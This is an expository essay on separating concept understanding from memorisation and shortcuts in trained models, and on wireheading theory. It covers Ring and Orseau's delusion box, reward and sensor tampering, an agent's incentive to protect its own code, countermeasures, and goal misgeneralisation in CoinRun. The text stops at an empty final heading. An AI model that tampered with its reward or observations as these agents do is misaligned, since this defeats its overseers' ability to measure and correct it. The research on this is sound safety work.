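# Do Trained Models Understand the Concepts They Learn? Experiments That Separate Understanding from Pattern Matching

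## What a test of understanding has to tell apart

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the steps. Such programs translate, play board games and hold conversations, and people disagree about whether they understand any of it. Right answers don't settle the question, because a program can reach them in different ways. It may have learned a concept, meaning a rule or structure that sorts or generates cases, including cases absent from its training. Or it may have memorized individual answers, or learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the concept. Researchers have designed a range of experiments to tell these possibilities apart.

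Addition modulo 113 illustrates the difficulty. The sum of two whole numbers modulo 113 is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by 113. For example, 110 + 5 is 115, which leaves a remainder of 2. If both numbers run from 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to write out in a table. One program could store this table and look up every answer, while another could calculate each answer from the rule with one line of code. Both would answer every question in the table correctly, so their answers would not show which program used the rule.

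### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is usually the output. The values computed in the layers, called activations, change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

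To train a network, a program repeatedly runs it on examples (the training data), measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. Nobody writes rules into the network or chooses which features of the examples it should rely on, so researchers have to find out after training what it relies on.

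A language model is a neural network for text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokeniser, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Most language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a passage in parallel. Their central mechanism, self-attention, sets how much each token affects the processing of another, so that "it" can draw on the noun it refers to. The basic training task is to predict the next token. A token can also stand for a number from 0 to 112 or a move in a game, which is why some experiments on arithmetic and board games use the same kind of network.

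Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The parameters start at their values from the earlier training, so what the model has already learned affects what it learns next.

### Stored answers and shortcuts

Memorisation is success that depends on stored training examples rather than on a regularity behind them. Generalisation is correct behaviour on cases absent from the training data. The usual way to separate them is to hold some cases back, for example by training a network on 60% of the table and testing it on the rest. A program that has stored only its training pairs can do no better on the held-out cases than guess, which gives the right answer once in 113 times, while a program that uses the rule answers them all correctly. This test requires cases the program hasn't stored. If it has stored all 12,769 entries, its answers to questions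 from the table will be the same as those of a program that uses the rule.

Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which neural networks memorised random labels for millions of data points, where there was no principle to learn. A model whose training text contained the exam questions could answer from memory, like a student who has found the answer key. Checking the training text for word-for-word copies doesn't rule this out. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, a model can piece a memory together from several passages that only partly overlap.

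Shortcuts are harder to catch, because a model that uses one can still pass a test on cases held back from training. A proxy is a feature that accompanies the concept in the training data but may not accompany it elsewhere. Suppose every training pair has a sum below 113. That is true of 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs, and for all of them the remainder equals the ordinary sum. A network could learn ordinary addition and get all of these pairs right, including those left out of training. It would therefore generalise to new pairs of this kind, but it would get the other 6,328 pairs wrong. For 110 + 5, for example, it would answer 115 instead of 2. A difference between the kind of cases a model was trained on and the kind it is later given is called a distribution shift.

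Language contains many proxies that a model can use in place of understanding. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) describes a test in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", "it" refers to the sports car, but replacing "faster" with "slower" makes "it" refer to the mail truck. A model can get both right without common sense about vehicles, just by associating sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness. Models of that period scored about 97% on one set of such sentences, roughly the human level, but many of the sentences allowed this kind of guess.

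### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines a lookup table large enough for an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of strings of sentences that someone could type within an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team picking out all the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and recording them on tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up.

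This machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. So the capacity to respond well can't be enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its behaviour matters too. Block argues that this doesn't give the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His play looks brilliant until you learn how he does it, and you can then change your mind about him without changing what you mean by "brilliant".

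Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. The complete table of additions is a Blockhead for arithmetic.

An obvious complaint is that the machine could never exist. Block put the number of strings for an hour's conversation at around 10^1500, more than there are particles in the universe, and replied that he needs only logical possibility, since his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out what physics would allow. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations grows as 2 to the power of 16.7*t*, where *t* is the length in seconds. If a store of radius *r* holds α*r*³ bits, the longest conversation it can cover is

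*t* = log₂(α*r*³) / 16.7 seconds.

Extra space adds very little because the time covered grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. A store one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, covers 5.6 seconds. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side), covers less than 37 seconds, and making the universe ten times larger would add only 0.6 of a second.

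None of this undermines Block's point about definitions, which he had defended in advance, but it does matter for real machines. No real machine could keep up an hour of open conversation using a lookup table alone, whereas the addition table takes up only about 11 kilobytes. Pure lookup is therefore a serious possibility on a narrow test but impossible on a broad enough one. Between these extremes are mixtures of stored answers and tricks, which Block himself suggested as a more practical design. Millière and Buckner advise treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis for language models, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. They think the evidence does rule it out as a complete account.

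McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, also objects that the table needn't come from a team of clever people. An automatic procedure could produce it from a program that models a human mind, by working out all the responses in advance. Anyone willing to credit the original program with mental states should then credit the "optimised" version as well. This seems strained for arithmetic, because a table printed out by the rule and one copied from an answer sheet are the same table, and neither contains any answers modulo 127. Still, McDermott concludes only that one can't dismiss the table out of hand, and he is right that the word "lookup" isn't an argument by itself.

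### The pragmatist reply

Some researchers think Block's question about inner workings is the wrong one. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that our conception of a thing's practical effects is our whole conception of the thing. On this view, understanding a subject means answering questions about it well enough, and looking inside an agent adds nothing to what its answers already show.

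One definition of understanding starts with a domain, which consists of a set of questions, a probability distribution over them, a set of possible answers and a scoring function from 0 to 1. An agent understands the domain if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0) stays below a limit, such as 0.001. The definition tolerates ordinary mistakes and, where appropriate, "I don't know". Since an examiner can't ask every question, the test uses a random sample and aims for high confidence rather than certainty. The limit on ridiculous answers means that the sample must be large. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the examiner needs to ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers.

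If the domain is just those 12,769 questions, a pragmatist has to accept that the complete table understands addition modulo 113. But Leyton-Brown and Shoham add that natural domains are never small, and that a domain should include rephrasings of its questions. If this domain covers every modulus up to a million, the table needs more than 10^17 entries, while the rule needs one more variable. So Block and the pragmatists disagree less than it first appears about machines that someone could actually build.

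I think the choice of questions is a bigger problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham than Block's machine, because they take the domain and its distribution as given. An examiner who samples only pairs with a sum below 113 will certify ordinary addition, however high the statistical confidence required.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) shows how two people can agree on all the facts about two programs and still disagree about which one understands more. Both imagined programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real observations and gets 83% of an exam right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If performance on the exam *constitutes* understanding, LOOK-UP understands more. If performance is only *evidence* of something further, such as an internal model or a more general ability, EQUATION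 may well understand more. Asking about a time missing from the table would support that view, because EQUATION could give an answer and LOOK-UP couldn't.

### Freeborn's account

A definition that takes in both the behaviour and what lies behind it comes from Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, which also uses addition modulo 113 as one of its cases, in the form of a small network that learned it. An agent has "systematic understanding" of a property of some target system insofar as it meets four conditions:

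- it contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
- the model tracks the property systematically, without memorising it;
- suitable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to those of the target;
- the agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

In the arithmetic case, the property is the correct remainder for each pair. The bridge principles are conventions, such as which token stands for 110 and which output position stands for 2. Under the condition on derivation, the agent gets no credit for work that only an outside analyst does.

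The ban on memorising needs a test, and Freeborn takes one from information theory. Write *L*(*D*) for the length in bits of the shortest plain listing of the data, *L*(*H*) for the length of a hypothesis about them, and *L*(*D*|*H*) for whatever one still has to spell out once the hypothesis is in hand. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) < *L*(*D*).

A remainder between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits, so listing all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits and gives every answer, so none need to be listed. Even a rule that got 50 entries wrong would need only about 1,000 bits of corrections. A stored table, treated as a hypothesis about the data, is as long as the data and so doesn't compress them.

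Compression isn't sufficient for understanding, however. On the 6,441 pairs with small sums, the shortcut of ordinary addition compresses the answers slightly better than the true rule does, because it leaves out the division. Freeborn makes the same point with image classifiers that rely on texture or background, and says that such a system compresses noise instead of signal. "Noise" seems an odd word, because ordinary addition is a real regularity in those pairs, even though it doesn't hold for the rest of the table.

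Freeborn's robustness test rules out ordinary addition. The test is to change the question in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the answer stays the same. Going from 1 + 1 to 110 + 5 adds exactly 113 to the sum, so the remainder is 2 both times, but ordinary addition gives 2 and then 115. The complete table passes this test because it has every entry, but it fails on compression, so in a domain this small it takes both tests to exclude both the table and ordinary addition. Whoever builds the robustness test must also decide which changes shouldn't matter. Freeborn concedes that this depends on the investigator's interests, and in practice it requires already understanding the concept well.

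Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A program that uses only the fact that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* can drop nearly half its table, which shows a little understanding of addition. Kepler could derive the positions of Mars from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force, so Newton understood more. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers still dispute whether some kinds of understanding require consciousness, but Freeborn's four conditions don't include awareness, so meeting them does not establish whether a system is conscious.

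### Where the evidence comes from

A model's behaviour on new cases is the easiest evidence to collect, and the most useful new cases are those where the concept and a likely proxy give different answers. For example, ordinary addition and addition modulo 113 give the same answers for sums up to 112, so only questions with larger sums can show which one a model has learned.

Internal representations are a second source of evidence, and the one that can expose a complete lookup table. Researchers often look for a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the system that produced the training data. They start by training a probe, a small classifier or regression, to read a specified quantity from the activations. If a probe can recover the remainder from a middle layer, that layer contains information about the remainder. But a powerful enough probe could find the two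 original numbers in the activations and do the sum itself, so success with a simple probe is better evidence. The network may also make no use of the information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the printing works. The map represents the streets for a traveller who navigates by it, but the information about the ink plays no part in the journey. Yetman therefore requires that the system can exploit the information, that it behaves robustly because it does so, and that the internal state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

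Researchers test for a causal role with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, they can keep the question at 110 + 5 modulo 113 but alter the activations until the probe reads 111 instead of 110. The answer should then change from 2 to 3. If it stays at 2, the probe had found something the network wasn't using.

Finally, a test can look at how a model learns its next task. Two networks that answer all 12,769 questions correctly may differ when fine-tuned on a few dozen examples of a new task, the old remainder plus one. A network that computes the remainder needs only a small change, and might then get the thousands of other new answers right. One that stores each answer separately can learn the examples without changing its other answers. Many rules fit a few dozen examples, and the kind of rule a learner tends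 to adopt in such cases is its inductive bias. The network's answers beyond those examples are therefore a clue to what it had learned before.

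## Ring and Orseau's agents and the box that rewrites observations

A model that has a concept might not use it, though anyone who judges the model by its answers on new cases assumes it will. A system can know exactly how its world works and still do the wrong thing because its choices depend on something other than what its designer intended. Ring and Orseau (2011) gave a clear theoretical example in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined four agents that can learn anything about their surroundings that a computer program could express, gave them a device for falsifying their own observations, and argued that three of the four would use it constantly.

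The box is an extreme version of a familiar problem. Suppose someone wants a robot to explore, and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot will soon settle on turning in circles, which satisfies both conditions without exploring. A more intelligent robot could go further and tamper with the sensor that measures its success.

### How the agents choose

An agent here is a program that repeatedly sends an action to an environment and gets back an observation. The record of these exchanges so far is the history, *h*. The design follows AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. The agent's actions depend on a prior, a utility function and a horizon function.

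The prior, ρ, gives a starting weight to every computer program that might be the environment. AIXI's prior gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable at the start. A program is eliminated once it would have produced an observation different from the one the agent received. The total weight of the remaining programs is ρ(*h*), and the probability of a next observation is the share of this weight that belongs to programs predicting it.

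The utility function, *u*, gives each history a score, and the horizon function, *w*, sets how much a score at some future step counts now. The agent combines them in two equations:

*v*(*h*) = *w*(*t*, |*h*|) · *u*(*h*) + max over *a* of *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = sum over *o* of ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*)

Here *t* is the current step, |*h*| is the length of the history, *ha* is the history followed by the action *a*, and *hao* is *ha* followed by the observation *o*. The equation for *v*(*ha*) averages over the observations that might follow an action. The equation for *v*(*h*) adds the weighted utility of that step to the value of the best next action. Each equation uses the other, so the agent considers every possible future before it takes the action with the highest value.

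No computer could carry out this calculation in full. Ring and Orseau accept this because they are asking about theoretical limits, and only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. This also means nobody can blame the agents' bad behaviour on a lack of computing power.

All four agents use the equations above and differ only in what they score and when the score counts. The reinforcement-learning agent receives a numerical reward and tries to collect as much as possible, so its utility is the reward.

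| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of each observation | Every step up to *m* steps ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Every step, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | Every step up to *m* steps ahead, equally |
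| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), which rises as the agent rules out possible environments | Only the step *m* steps ahead |

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment stands for the world the designer cares about, and its observations pass through the box on their way to the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act on the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box copies observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with anything. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions work this way. P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing.

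For the reinforcement-learning agent, the best use of the box is obvious: report a reward of 1 at every step. Call the average reward it expects without the box *r*. If the agent programs the box to report 1, it gets an average of 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so this plan is worth at least P(DB). If it leaves the box alone, it gets *r* in a world with a box. In a world without one it gets at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most P(DB) · *r* + (1 − P(DB)). The agent will use the box, at the latest, when

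P(DB) > P(DB) · *r* + 1 − P(DB),

which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With *r* = 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that does well by honest means needs more evidence before it switches, but as long as *r* is below 1, enough evidence will make it switch. These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the agent gets a perfect reward in any world without a box. If the agent gets *r* there too, leaving the box alone is worth *r* overall, and the agent switches once P(DB) exceeds *r*, so the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.9.

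People call this behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to wireheading for the reinforcement-learning agent and a natural extension of the idea to agents that have no reward signal.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box to save time. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would meet its goal is 3 steps long, and achieving the goal without the box takes 10 steps. Each step of delay halves the value, so faking the observations is worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻³, and achieving the goal without the box is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will fake the observations if P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. Even if achieving the goal without the box takes only one step longer than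 faking it, the agent will fake the observations if P(DB) exceeds one half.

The prediction-seeking agent does best in a world it can predict perfectly. Ring and Orseau reason that each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes about −log₂ ρ(*q*) mistakes while learning an environment of weight ρ(*q*). If the true environment is complicated and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes. The programs that contain a delusion box have more weight in total. If that total is 2⁻²⁰, the agent needs only about 20 mistakes to become convinced that some kind of box exists. It can then set the box to output only zeros and never make another mistake, even though it has learned little about the inner environment.

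The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by using the box to fake its observations. Suppose eight programs remain, all containing the box, with equal weights that add up to 1. If the agent has the box print zeros for three steps, all eight programs predict the zeros, so none is ruled out, ρ(*h*) stays at 1, and the utility is −1. If it instead lets through three real observations, each of which contradicts half of the remaining programs, the total weight falls to 1/2, 1/4 and then 1/8, and the utility rises to −1/8. Observations the agent fabricates can't rule out any environment that lets it fabricate them. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce.

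Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent won't use the box "consistently". It may well try the box out to learn how it works.

### Lacking a concept and not pursuing it

Ring and Orseau also define a fully informed version of each agent, which knows from the start which program is the true environment. For the informed reinforcement-learning agent, P(DB) is 1, which is above every threshold, so it uses the box immediately. An agent that hasn't yet learned about the box keeps doing its intended task. Someone who judged the two by their behavior would conclude that the ignorant agent understood its task and the informed one didn't.

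Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors to report a win every time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about present-day training. A simple agent may merely associate reward with doing what people ask, whereas one with a strong understanding of the world may see that it could also tamper with the reward.

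So an agent can fail in two ways that look alike from outside. It may lack the concept, and then its model of the world gives wrong answers about some cases. Or it may have the concept but not pursue it, and then its model is right but its choice of action depends on something else. The chess program that tampers with its sensors can correctly identify which side is winning on the real board, so it hasn't learned anything wrong, unlike a network that has picked up ordinary addition in place of addition modulo 113. But its utility depends on the sensor reading. The reward is a proxy for winning, and tampering lets the program get a high reward without winning.

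But what an agent pursues soon affects what it knows. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it still observes the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations altogether, which Ring and Orseau describe as blinding themselves. Their knowledge may be excellent when they first use the box, but they won't find out if the inner environment changes afterwards.

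The argument about the prediction-seeking agent applies only to agents whose actions affect what they will have to predict. A language model's basic training task is also prediction, but the training text is fixed beforehand, so nothing the model outputs can make the next passage easier to predict.

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and the support for them "arguments", because most of the arguments fall short of rigorous proof. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only the fully informed version, and they merely expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also assume that the other agents have explored enough to become confident about the box, which isn't guaranteed. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, report that AIXI doesn't in general explore enough to reach the best possible behaviour, even in the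 long run. A reinforcement-learning agent might therefore never discover the box, but it would then behave well out of ignorance, so the distinction would still hold.

A more serious difference between these agents and trained models is that Ring and Orseau wrote a utility function into each agent, so there is no doubt about what it pursues. A neural network has no utility function written into it, and it may end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, so researchers have to infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour.

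In the rest of the 2011 paper, the environment can overwrite the agents' code, which makes them mortal. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because with the box available, only a change to its code can reduce its reward. The knowledge-seeking agent must protect its code too, but it also still has to learn something.

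### Hibbard's reply

For all three agents that use the box, utility depends on what they observe. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argues that it doesn't have to. His first example is his dogs. They are out of sight, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it from his mental model of the world rather than from anything he can currently see. He therefore has a reason to avoid any delusion that would make that model inaccurate.

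In his proposal, the agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from the whole history of its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. Since it can't be sure of the state, it averages utility over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given the history.

In one of his examples, the environment contains a switch that holds its position for four steps and then takes a random one. At each step the agent guesses where the switch will be at the next step, and it scores 1 if the guess is right. The agent can see the switch, but it also has a delusion box that can overwrite what it sees. If it watches the switch, it gets three of every four guesses right and has an even chance on the other, for an average score of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the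 box off. If the utility function instead compared the guess with the agent's *observation*, the agent could have the box display whatever it had guessed and would score 1 every time. The environment and the agent's knowledge of it would be the same under either utility function.

In his other example, utility depends on a variable that the agent never sees and has to infer from two that it sees. The three variables normally run through a fixed cycle of seven states, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. An agent that blinded itself would gradually become less sure where it was in the cycle, and its guesses would get worse.

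In both examples, the agent avoids the box because it needs fresh information. Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing. He also says that he offers examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. His examples do not contradict Ring and Orseau's results, which concern utility functions defined only on observations.

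Hibbard objects to knowledge-seeking as a general solution because its utility function is so specialised, while people want agents that do particular jobs. But his own approach requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description must then match something in that model. "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" works only if the model contains John Smith and his health in a form that fits the description. Hibbard's agent can also make honest mistakes, because its utility depends on its model and a gap in its understanding becomes an error in what it tries to bring about. As he remarks in the 2013 note, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

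Everitt and Hutter accept that such an agent wouldn't wirehead, but they doubt that anyone could write the utility function for a vague aim like making humans happy, especially if the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can read. They propose that the agent treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They show that this alone changes nothing, because such an agent assigns every action exactly the same value as a reinforcement-learning agent does.

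Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. For any state it might bring about, the agent estimates how likely its sensor is to report a reward of 1 and how likely the true utility function is to give that state a 1. These estimates agree if the sensor works. If the agent has rewired the sensor, it is almost certain to see a 1 but has no more reason than before to think the state deserves one. The restriction forbids any action after which the estimates would differ, so the agent's understanding of tampering stops it from tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the agent's values depend on the state of the world and its prior beliefs about utility, and no longer on the reward it expects to see. Their paper leaves open how to build the two estimates so that they reliably agree when the sensor works.

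### When noise passes for knowledge

Orseau (2011) continued with the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, which describes it as an agent that needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely. He proved that, for a class of horizon functions, it eventually behaves as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. He told MIRI that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking, though he wasn't certain. Hibbard's examples look like exceptions, at least where the designer knows what to look for in the environment.

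In the same interview, however, Orseau admitted that the agent may treat noise as information and stare forever at a television showing static. He added that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'".

The weakness comes from −ρ(*h*), which is high whenever the agent sees something improbable. If every possible environment is deterministic, each one predicts a single observation at each step. An observation can then be improbable only because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so a surprise always rules something out. If environments can contain chance events, an observation can also be improbable because it is random. Aslanides and colleagues show the two sources in one formula. The probability that the agent gives to an observation *e* is

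ξ(*e*) = sum over ν of *w*(ν) · ν(*e*),

where *w*(ν) is the agent's confidence in the environment ν and ν(*e*) is the probability of *e* in that environment. A low ξ(*e*) may come from uncertainty in *w* or from noise in ν, and an agent that simply looks for low values can't tell which.

They therefore call such agents entropy-seeking, where entropy measures how unpredictable something is. One version, the Square agent, has the utility −ξ, in line with the 2011 design, and another, the Shannon agent, has −log ξ. For example, an agent might choose between watching a screen that shows one of 1,024 symbols at random and looking round a corner where it expects one of two equally likely things. With logarithms to base 2, the Shannon agent gets 10 bits from every glance at the screen and 1 bit from the corner, so it will never leave the screen, although it learns nothing there.

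Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this by changing what counts as knowledge. The utility of their agent, called KL-KSA, is the drop in its uncertainty about which environment it is in:

*u* = entropy of *w* before the observation − entropy of *w* after it.

The random screen now scores 0, because no symbol changes the agent's beliefs about the environment. The corner still scores 1 bit, but only once. Orseau and colleagues prove that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so it generalises rather than memorises. They also show that it avoids traps it couldn't escape. A prediction-seeking agent might enter such a trap, because a place where nothing changes is perfectly predictable.

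### The AIXIjs simulations

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built scaled-down versions of these agents that run in a web browser, and Aslanides and colleagues published the main results the following year. The agents live in a 10 × 10 maze and see only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser that gives 100 points with 75% probability at each step. It looks like an empty tile, so an agent has to stand on it to tell the difference. Each agent plans by sampling 600 possible futures, up to six steps ahead. The knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward-seeking one only in their utility function, so comparing them is a fair test of its effect.

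In a test named "Hooked on noise", Aslanides put a tile that emits random observations next to the starting position. The Square and Shannon agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring. KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze normally.

The agents also differed in the ordinary maze, where the only randomness was in the dispenser. The table gives the share of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. Some agents started with complete information except for the dispenser's location, while others also had to learn the layout tile by tile.

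| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Layout unknown too |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Square | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Shannon | 65.9% | 72.7% |

If the dispenser's location is the only thing an agent doesn't know, it has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. KL-KSA then wanders at random, because every action is equally worthless to it. The entropy-seeking agents stay on the dispenser because it is the only unpredictable thing in the maze. When the layout is also unknown, KL-KSA passes over the dispenser and keeps exploring. The gap between Square and Shannon is weaker evidence about their goals, because Aslanides traces it to the planner. The planner needs to know the largest possible utility, and the Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit.

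An instructive result came about by accident. In the setting where only the location was unknown, the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, so Aslanides compared the agents on points collected. Both entropy-seeking agents collected more than the reward-seeking one. Their scores alone would suggest that they were skilfully pursuing reward, but reward played no part in their utility. The other test separates the two goals because its noise tile is unpredictable but gives no reward. Aslanides couldn't explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. He considered a quirk of the planner and a bug in the code and found neither likely, so the size of the difference deserves some caution.

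AIXIjs also includes a small version of the delusion box, a tile that lets the agent replace every future reward with the largest integer the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. The reward-seeking agent begins by searching for the dispenser, as its designer would want. When it comes within six steps of the tile, which is as far ahead as it can plan, it abandons the search and goes straight to the tile. After that, every action is equally good by its utility function, and it does nothing useful again. The utility function is the same throughout, and the agent behaves well at first only because the tile is too far away to enter its plans.

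An agent can also stay ignorant permanently. Aslanides gave another agent a strong prior belief that the squares next to it were traps. It lost 1 point for each step it waited and would have lost 5 in a trap, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run and never learned that there were no traps. An agent with such beliefs would also leave a delusion box alone, as long as the box was out of reach.

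This demonstration takes place in a toy maze, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still describes empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited. Theory has advanced further than experiment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, partly in the hope that users could specify their own. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen et al., 2019) presents Inq, an agent that seeks knowledge as a means of getting reward. The more Inq expects exploring to reduce its uncertainty, the more likely it is to explore. If it plans over a bounded horizon, its performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including random ones. But Inq still maximises reward, so Ring and Orseau's argument applies whenever that reward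 passes through something Inq can rewrite. Its thorough exploration would also make it more likely to find the box.

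## Trained agents whose goal is separated from its usual sign

To infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour, researchers usually build a training environment in which the intended goal and a proxy always occur together. They train the agent there until it does well, then separate the goal from the proxy and watch which one it follows.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that acts incompetently because its skills didn't carry over has a different problem.

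### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, as a test of generalisation. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route.

Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level in training, but at a random reachable spot in the test levels. In the test levels, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

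An agent that ignores coins will still run into many by accident, so its score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that moved or jumped right at random. The difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent.

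Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and more randomness reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and the trained agents went on to find coins anywhere. So this kind of network can learn to go for the coin, but when the coin was always at the end, its inductive bias favoured a different rule that fitted the training levels equally well.

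That rule could have been "go to the wall" or "go right". To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and having a coin in the level made no significant difference to it. The network had therefore learned one proxy for choosing moves, going right, and another for estimating reward, getting to the wall.

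### Missing the concept or not using it

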